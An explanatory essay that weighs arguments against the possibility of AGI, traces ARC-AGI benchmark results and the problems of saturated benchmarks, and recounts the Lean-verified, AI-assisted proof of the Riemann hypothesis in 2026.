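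Ingenia's ideal conditions make the problem easier in some respects, but requiring the method to work on any distribution makes it harder. The theorem is therefore not a safe minimum estimate of the real difficulty.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij thinks it matters that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes very little, because a computer can also quickly produce nonsense that no person would write.

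A better defence is that people with pen and paper can carry out almost any algorithm, including ones whose output looks random, such as hash functions, so human behaviour would contain some patterns that no machine can learn. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the training examples include what people write down along the way, and that the task becomes unnatural if they don't. Neither machines nor other people can learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, so this is hardly a human ability that machines lack.

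A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks learn easily from photographs because their design suits images. Children learn to behave like the people around them from a modest number of examples because evolution has given them brains that suit the task. The theorem is supposed to cover every possible method, including a child's brain.

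This does not strictly contradict the theorem, which describes how the computation required grows as situations get longer, but not the length at which it becomes infeasible. People only deal with situations of limited length, so the theorem does not show that learning human behaviour is infeasible at the lengths that matter. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour, but his objection is enough to defeat the claim that the theorem proves they cannot.

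### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the thesis of a book they first published in 2022. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human body in a natural and social environment.
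3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. Intelligent behaviour depends on the whole system, which is why a drug that disturbs only part of the brain's working can impair it.
5. So no program will reproduce human intelligence.

They call a system complex if its parts evolve and depend on one another, it keeps exchanging energy with its surroundings, and it has no fixed range of possible states. As a result, its behaviour is non-ergodic, which means that following one case for a long time doesn't give the same average as looking at many cases at once.

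They show how the two can differ with a bet borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin flip multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, so the bet appears to gain 5 percent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she started with, a loss of about 5 percent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

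Suppose many people each start with $100 and play 100 rounds. Their expected average at the end is about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses ends with 52 cents. About 86 percent of players end up with less than they started with, and a few enormous winners account for the average. The average is therefore a very poor guide to what is likely to happen to one player.

Machine learning depends on a similar assumption. Engineers measure a system's errors on past examples and expect similar errors in use, which is justified only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition because people and their surroundings keep changing. Good results in training therefore wouldn't guarantee good results later.

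The bet's rules fit in one sentence, and anyone who knows them can calculate both averages exactly, so the bet does not show that non-ergodic processes cannot be described mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the bet does not generalise to real complex systems. Their conclusion therefore depends on step 3, the claim that nobody can find the rules of such systems.

The lack of a guarantee also doesn't prove impossibility. A nurse who moves to a hospital in another country has no mathematical guarantee that her experience will carry over, but much of it does. Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. Since they are materialists, they have to accept that some arrangement of matter can do this.

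They do not think this helps engineers. One common reply is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They answer that this theorem does not show that training will find the right network, or that human behaviour is a fixed function at all. Another reply is that a computer could simulate the brain's physics. They answer that this would require knowing the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure.

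### Rapaport's reply

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, answered the first edition of the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". It can mean that we know of no mathematics that models complex systems, or that no such mathematics exists. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, but he thinks their evidence supports only the first.

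Rapaport points to their statements that complex systems do not fit "any known type of mathematical model" and that nobody can model the nervous system with "any existing form of mathematics". They admit that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but say that this problem would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and they cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such an advance. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He finds nothing in the book comparable to Turing's proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will stop. Turing assumed that such a program existed and derived a contradiction.

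The 2026 essay confirms his reading in part. Landgrebe and Smith say there that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions for the brain's dynamics, but they do not claim that the dynamics are uncomputable once known. They may be right, but this is a forecast about what people can achieve in mathematics and measurement, and such forecasts have a mixed record.

Rapaport also doubts that anyone needs a complete model. Every scientific model leaves things out, and so does every person's picture of the world. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the reliability that mathematical proof provides. But human drivers have nothing like it, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

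### Whether exceeding people requires modelling them

A proof that nobody can model the human mind would not by itself show that nobody can build a more capable one. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player without any model of how people play Go. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem has the same gap, because it concerns programs that behave as people do. A system could behave unlike people and still outperform them at medicine or engineering.

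Landgrebe and Smith have a good answer to the example of Go. The game has fixed rules and a fixed board, which makes it what they call a logic system, and machines can excel at those without contradicting their argument. A machine working in the real world would have to deal with another complex system, its environment, and they think a program would need an adequate model of that too.

But people deal with the same environment without an adequate model of it. Evolution also produced brains without a model of a brain, through variation and selection, and training a neural network is broadly similar. Landgrebe and Smith reply that training also yields a model, a huge implicit one, and that no such model will ever be good enough for a complex system. This reply is no longer a proof, because whether a trained system copes well enough with a changing world can be tested.

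### Language models as the wrong route

Some well-known critics of AI make a more limited claim. In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined two people on separate desert islands who exchange messages by underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen dry land taps the cable and learns which replies usually follow which messages. Eventually it takes one islander's place and manages small talk. Then the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, so it cannot help.

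If Bender and Koller are right, engineers who want understanding have to give their systems more than text. They allow that a system with other data could learn some meaning. Van Rooij and colleagues quote Bender and Koller's question of whether the hill that AI researchers are climbing so fast "is the right hill", which leaves room for other approaches. Guerzhoy, who has also written a reply to the octopus argument, thinks the history of physics bears on whether a learner with suitable inductive biases could learn to predict physical processes.

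Similarly, Bui (2025) argues in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that current neural networks will not produce AGI at any scale, and then outlines what a better design would need. Rapaport doubts that language models understand anything, yet thinks AGI may well be possible. A critic of language models can consistently believe that some other machine will match us, but people often cite such critics as if they had shown that no machine ever will.

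### What would refute each argument

A program that proved many new theorems would not refute Lucas or Penrose, because it would still have a Gödel sentence of its own. But if an emulation of a mathematician's brain ran on an ordinary computer and did mathematics as well as she had, Penrose would be wrong that her thinking depends on physics no computer can simulate. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem is pure mathematics, so no observation could refute it.

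Van Rooij and colleagues' claim about AI is easier to test than it looks, because a program has to do only slightly better than chance to meet their standard. Language models give sensible answers to a great many questions, which random strings of words almost never do. The theorem's defenders can reply that the real difficulty begins with longer situations. They could then name a length and say how well a program trained on human data would have to do at that length for them to give up the claim.

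Van Rooij and colleagues write that if you find your AI very human-like, "then you are not testing it critically enough". Applying that rule to every success makes their claim impossible to refute. They also say that AI will be wrong in exponentially many situations, but a program can be wrong in that many and still be right in nearly all of them. There are about 10³⁰ situations that take 100 bits to describe, so a program that got 99 percent of them right would still get about 10²⁸ wrong.

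Landgrebe and Smith's book makes one prediction that people can already check. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to give replies that fit the whole of any given conversation. Rapaport observed in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably gives such replies, though he denied that it understands them. If he is right about the replies, they are evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's view of which tasks need an adequate model, though they may not affect the rest of the argument.

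In the 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith describe a further test, which they expect machines to fail. It uses problems that developers have kept out of training, that keep changing, and that nobody can prepare for. They argue that a machine cannot handle a sequence of words or symbols missing from its training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since machines can answer long questions, most of which have never appeared anywhere before. A fairer reading is that machines will fail on unfamiliar kinds of problems. A system that kept solving such problems for years, about as reliably as people do, would refute that.

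## ARC-AGI, a test built to show what machines lacked

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published a thousand puzzles intended to be impossible to prepare for, seven years before Landgrebe and Smith called for such problems. People could solve nearly all of them, but as far as he knew, no existing machine learning method could make progress on them. That stayed roughly true for five years. Machines have since scored highly on the original puzzles and on two harder successors, and people disagree about how much of this is due to general intelligence and how much to preparation.

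### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that engineers can give a program skill at any task they know about in advance, either by writing their own knowledge of the task into it, as Deep Blue's builders did, or by giving it more practice. He imagined a program that stores situations with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by using the response to the most similar one. With unlimited practice it could master any video game, but it would learn nothing it could use in a different one.

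He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. In simplified form, each task adds this much to a system's intelligence:

skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is difficult when the test situations differ a lot from the practice ones. The full measure averages over a range of tasks that Chollet calls the scope.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days. A person who played ten games a day for forty years would play about 146,000. The program became stronger than any such person, but Chollet's formula divides its result by its experience, which was more than thirty times the person's. The formula also lowers the person's score for what evolution has built into her brain, though nobody knows how to measure that.

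Chollet did not claim that his definition of intelligence was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, expresses doubt that intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. That is enough for a test, because a machine that learns new things badly lacks something people have, whatever else intelligence includes.

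### One of the puzzles

Chollet called his collection the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second. This invented puzzle uses a rule from one of his examples:

| | Shapes in the first grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
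| Example 1 | three small red Ls, two large blue squares | one red L |
| Example 2 | one large red L, two small blue squares | one blue square |
| Example 3 | one small green cross, three large grey squares | one grey square |
| Test | two red Ls, four yellow bars, three blue squares | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be to copy the red shape, the smallest shape or the most common shape. The second example rules out the red shape. The third rules out the smallest, which is the green cross. That leaves the most common, so the answer is one yellow bar. The solver must also work out the size of the answer grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

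The puzzles use no words and require no knowledge beyond what Chollet thinks people are born with, such as that objects persist, that some things have goals, and how to count small numbers. He kept 200 puzzles secret so that nobody could program the answers in advance.

### Three versions and their human testers

Two people who tried the secret puzzles in the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, scored 97 and 98 percent. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes several flaws in that version. In the first competition, in 2020, the entries together solved 49 percent of the secret puzzles, mostly by trying enormous numbers of short programs until one fitted. The organisers also used the same 100 puzzles in four competitions and gave out about 10,000 scores, each of which revealed a little about the hidden answers.

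ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in a single puzzle. In one, the solver must cut out a framed area, resize the coloured shapes, and fit each one into its matching hole. People need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version and a few minutes for one from the second.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets a few buttons and no instructions, and has to discover what the buttons do and what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games avoid letters, numbers and even conventions such as green meaning "go". The foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, scores each level by the number of actions taken:

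level score = (human baseline ÷ machine's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25 percent and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count more than early ones.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the second and third versions. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* misstates this as humans generally scoring close to 100 percent. The foundation paid members of the public to try each item and kept only the items that at least two people solved, so the 100 percent follows from how it chose them. On ARC-AGI-2, individuals solved 66 percent of the test grids they attempted. On ARC-AGI-3, the baseline is the median among players who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. A typical person would therefore score below 100 percent on either test, and a machine can beat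 most people without a perfect score.

### The scores

Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 20 to about 34 percent. A competition then raised it to 55.5 percent, and in early December 2024 Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) still called the test unbeaten in *ARC Prize 2024*. Later that month OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, scored 88 percent at a cost of about $20,000 a puzzle. The version OpenAI later released scored 53 percent at its medium setting.

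The same released model scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a result the test's designers consider too low to be meaningful. By late 2025, the best system scored 54 percent at a cost of $30 per puzzle, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the test's three versions.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, low compute | 76% | $200 a puzzle |
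| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, high compute | 88% | $20,000 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3, medium | 3% | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | late 2025 | best system | 54% | $30 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | best system | above 90% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | $475 a game |
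| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's features | 99.9% | $340 a game |

For comparison, the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Why one model got two scores

A harness is the software around a model during a test. It sends the model each new screen, passes on the model's action, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard one, which is the same for every company, discards the model's hidden reasoning after each move and keeps only whatever notes the model writes for itself. The other uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress the record when it gets long.

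Keeping the model's reasoning affected its score more than raising its reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 percent in OpenAI's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. Many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent in OpenAI's harness with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored in the standard one. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

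Some harnesses supply much of the reasoning a model would otherwise have to do. Before the launch, a team at Duke University designed one around three of the public games. On a variant of another game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without the harness and 97.1 percent with it, but on yet another it scored 0 both times. The team had in effect supplied a strategy that suited some games. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI's features only manage memory, so it is fair to count them as part of the system that customers use. The 62.7 percent score is still the better one for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

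Astra also learned quickly. With OpenAI's features and at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. In a statement published by OpenAI, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

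ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it had said that a top score would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Unlike nearly everything people learn to do, the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

### What a saturated benchmark shows

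A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near the maximum. Its scores then no longer show which of those systems is better, and the high scores may come from something other than the ability its designers meant to measure.

One possibility is contamination, which means that the test questions, or very similar ones, were in the training data. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning included the phrase "Target is Green (3)". The prompt contained only numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, but 3 is the code for green in ARC's files. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that the model had seen a lot of ARC data. Developers can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Chollet described this way of gaining skill through training data in 2019 and advised against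 tasks for which anyone can generate new examples at will, but his own format turned out to allow it.

*PotARCin* (2026) also questions whether a model that produces one correct grid on ARC-AGI-1 has learned the rule well enough to reuse it on closely related problems.

Faulty questions are another problem. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was for a time the standard test of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after an audit, which Landgrebe and Smith describe. The auditors checked 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. A score of 80 percent could therefore have been too low because of the flawed problems or too high because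 of memorized solutions.

Leading models scored about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that draws on private code, when it came out in 2025. Similar models scored over 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the gap is partly because the new problems are longer and harder.

Even a sound test becomes a worse measure of ability once companies compete to score well on it, an effect economists call Goodhart's law. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith think such cases seriously weaken the evidence for general intelligence, but they accept that a bad test does not show that the ability is missing.

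The main reply is that AI systems have also beaten newly written tests, and sooner each time. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about sixteen months and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. Having learned from the first two tests, the foundation published only 25 of the new games, made those easier than the rest, and kept hidden 110 others with mostly different mechanics. OpenAI may have trained Astra on games in the same style, and the score doesn't show whether it did. But Astra could not have won the hidden games with stored answers, so this result is much better evidence of an ability to learn than a high score on ARC-AGI-2.

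A high score on the day a new test is released would be very strong evidence of general ability, because preparation couldn't explain it. First-day scores have so far been close to zero, but the designers deliberately look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current machines. A low first-day score shows that such tasks still existed, but it gives little evidence of how common they are among the things people do.

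### Definitions that try to score AGI

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have tried to score AGI directly. Their 2025 definition uses a well-educated adult as the standard and divides human ability into ten parts, each worth 10 percent of the total. By their count, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Because each part counts for only 10 percent, a system could score 90 percent overall without being able to remember anything from one day to the next.

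Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AGI already existed. A month later, the best model scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The argument and the score can both be correct, because the argument concerned what the systems could already do, while the test measured how well they learned something unfamiliar. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems meet them easily, and that Chollet's definition may be so narrow that it measures aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

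The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a much harder test. Live Science describes their list of ten tasks, which require a machine to match the best human experts at work such as writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. No single person could do all ten, so a machine that did would be more capable overall than any human.

These definitions disagree partly because each gives weight to different tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this is unavoidable. He shows that a claim that a system is general has no definite meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. Its generality is then an average:

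generality = sum over all tasks of (share of the task × score on it)

Suppose a system scores 95 percent on office work and 20 percent on unfamiliar games. Its average is 87.5 percent if office work makes up nine tenths of the tasks, but 57.5 percent if it makes up half.

Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as general, but this affects only systems that had barely passed. If 1 percent of the weight moves from tasks that a system always solves to tasks that it always fails, its average falls by just one percentage point. A slight change to every task at once is more worrying, as the strange play that defeated KataGo showed.

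Researchers can still compare machines with people despite Majumdar's result, because both can attempt the same tasks. Chollet made a similar argument in 2019. He wrote that human intelligence is itself specialised, since people are very good at finding a short route through a set of points but poor at finding the longest one. He therefore thought AI researchers should measure machines against human abilities, and he saw no reason to assume that human efficiency was an upper limit.

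### Whether the standard has moved

People who work on AI have long complained that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that each time a computer learned to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said it was not thinking. Chollet replied that skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in people, because they aren't born knowing chess and must use a general ability to learn it. A program can reach the same skill with a method that is useless for anything else, in which case the skill reflects the intelligence of its programmers.

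The history of ARC-AGI mostly supports him. Chollet's definition has hardly changed since 2019, and when he published his first test he listed its weaknesses, including the risk of shortcuts. He suggested that a better test would let the solver interact with a task and would measure how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 is close to that description, which he wrote years before any machine's performance gave him a reason to want a harder test. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, has a less stable standard. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that it has been "a bit of a moving benchmark", because what it takes to convince us changes.

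Passing ARC is now taken to mean less than it was in 2019. That year, Chollet suggested that a machine with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative. Machines have now reached such results three times, and his foundation says that none of them amounts to AGI. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the remaining gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". This is reasonable as long as some result would count as closing the gap. The foundation's definition suggests that the gap would be closed if test designers searched hard for things that ordinary people learn quickly and machines do not, and found none.

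The next version may not keep to that standard. ARC Prize says it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Most people could not do either in a 90-minute session, so a machine that failed such a test might still learn as well as they do.

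## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Nobody had proved the hypothesis in the 167 years since Bernhard Riemann proposed it. Programs that check proofs have found no error in Alpöge's. It is the best evidence so far that an AI system can help solve a problem that the most able people in a field had failed to solve. It is less clear how much the proof shows about what AI systems can do alone, because Alpöge chose the approach and nobody yet fully understands the argument.

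### What the hypothesis says

A prime number is a whole number above 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7. Primes make up 25 percent of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8 percent of those up to a million. They seem to turn up at random, but Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many there are below any limit. For the first million numbers, the formula gives about 78,627 primes, and the true count is 78,498 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*).

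Riemann linked the errors in such estimates to the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, this function is an infinite sum, which also equals an infinite product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … = 1/(1 − 1/2ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/3ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/5ˢ) × …

The zeta function's sum over whole numbers equals its product over primes because every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where a is the real part and i is the square root of −1. He studied the function's zeros, the values of s for which ζ(s) = 0. Some lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians understand those well. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the remaining zeros have a real part of exactly ½.

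Each of these other zeros adds an error to the estimate of how many primes there are below a limit x. If the zero's real part is a, that error grows roughly like xᵃ. When x is 10²⁰, x^½ is 10¹⁰ and x^0.9 is 10¹⁸, so a single zero with a real part of 0.9 could eventually make the estimate far worse. Any zeros off the line would come in mirror-image pairs, one on each side, so one of each pair would have a real part above ½. The hypothesis therefore amounts to the claim that the primes follow the estimate about as closely as possible.

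Most mathematicians already believed this, and many had published theorems that hold only if it is true. But few experts worked on the hypothesis directly, because nobody saw a clear way to prove it. In March 2026 Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the best-known living mathematicians, said people prized the problem because they were pretty sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI).

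*The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey from February, shows how far specialists had got. It describes a procedure that approximates the first 50 zeros using only the primes below 13, with an error of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵ in the best case. It also proves that the approximate zeros lie exactly on the line. To prove the hypothesis this way, someone would still have to show that the approximate zeros converge on the true ones as the procedure uses more primes. The survey presents this as a promising direction for research.

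### AI and mathematics earlier in 2026

On 20 May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Understanding AI, this was the first time a language model had resolved even a somewhat famous problem.

In August Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but in trying it found a new bound on the zeros of the zeta function, which Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then examined. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a fair description of the bound, but a proof followed about three months later.

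The hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. Another concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of that problem in which an outside force pushes on the fluid. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University professor, released their own proof that some fluid equations break down after a finite time under such a force. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations false.

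Accounts differ about how much of the problem OpenAI solved. Understanding AI says the company solved it, while ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* says OpenAI's tools helped to solve part of it, at a reported cost of $15 million and with 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on 20 November, the day the Riemann proof came out.

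In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Understanding AI counted 706 significant results, and TNW counted 722 papers. One of OpenAI's arguments gave Alpöge a clue. He writes that he immediately recognised the argument as a simplified form of a method that Sergei Stepanov had published in 1969.

### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note on his website and did not publish a conventional paper. He included a timeline that Claude had drawn up, with 20 dated steps between 6 October and 16 November. He also linked to about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

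Stepanov's method applies to a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which mathematicians proved long ago. It limits how many points a curve can have. Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every one of the points. A polynomial's degree, which is its highest power of x, limits how many zeros it can have, and repeated zeros count more than once. For example, (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3. So if a polynomial of degree d has a zero that repeats m times at each of N points, then:

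N × m ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d ÷ m

If the degree is 1,000, there can be up to 1,000 points when each zero occurs once, but at most 50 when each repeats 20 times. This repetition, called multiplicity, makes the method powerful. Mathematicians test for it with derivatives, which measure how fast something changes, but whole numbers have no derivatives.

Alpöge says that he was combining two different ideas in a simple practice problem, which suggested a substitute for multiplicity. He then steered the work towards a similar situation for the primes, where a chain of transformations called theta lifts could serve as that substitute, with each lift imitating one more repetition. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which would be 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge writes that this suggestion alone would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

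He says that he supplied the direction and the analogies, and that Claude supplied much of the technical mathematics. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he has little mastery of one of the main subjects the proof uses. For the parts where Claude was the expert, he paraphrased a machine-written summary, and he warns that it "might make zero sense".

Nearly everything known about this division of labour comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* reports that he released the proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had just raised about $81 billion. He called the timing horrible and said that a cynical reading of it was false. The timing is a reason to want a second account of who did what, though it has no bearing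 on whether the proof is correct.

In a footnote, Alpöge wrote that he had also produced an explanation of more than 250,000 pages. Newspapers around the world repeated the figure. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that on 23 November he said the claim was a joke and apologised for the confusion. He had hoped that readers would notice the absurdly pedantic opening of the supposed Theorem 1, which says that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. But 17 million lines of code over 250,000 pages would be 68 lines a page, so the figure did not look impossible. He also admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

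### What the checkers confirmed

A large part of Lean translates what people or AI systems write into a very basic logical language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that each step in that language follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The check works the same way whatever the theorem is about, and whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

On 12 November Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask of any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. When Alpöge's proof appeared eight days later, volunteers went through them in about a day. The Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, gave their answers on 21 November in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces in English:

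1. *Is the statement correct?* The proof uses the version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had already examined.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
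4. *Is the proof valid?* Lean's own kernel and several other checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in different programming languages.

The first and third questions matter because a program can correctly prove the wrong theorem. A careless or dishonest author could define the zeta function slightly differently, prove something easy about it, and call the result the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge could not have done this, because Loeffler and Stoll had written the formal statement more than a year earlier, as part of a project for Mathlib described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

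Like any software, Lean's kernel has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that using several kernels helps because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them if different people write them in different languages. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. They worked from an exported file that contained only data, so hidden code in Alpöge's files could not interfere with them.

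Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran his own checks, told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong was "approximately zero". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports this and compares the case with the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced that proof in 1998, and after four years a panel of twelve referees was still only 99 percent certain of it. Hales then started a project to check it by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014. The checkers needed only a day for Alpöge's proof because he and Claude had already written it in Lean.

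The joint statement covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge's code also proves a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to count primes within particular groups, such as those that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Sutherland's checks covered that result too. Hypotheses about wider families of functions remain open.

A Lean check doesn't show why a theorem is true, which ideas in its proof will be useful elsewhere, or how much of the work a machine did.

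### Where review and the prize stand

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released two shorter versions of the proof. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the more readable version has about 300,000 lines and the more compact one has 76,000, which makes it 99.6 percent shorter than the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version the next day and found no errors.

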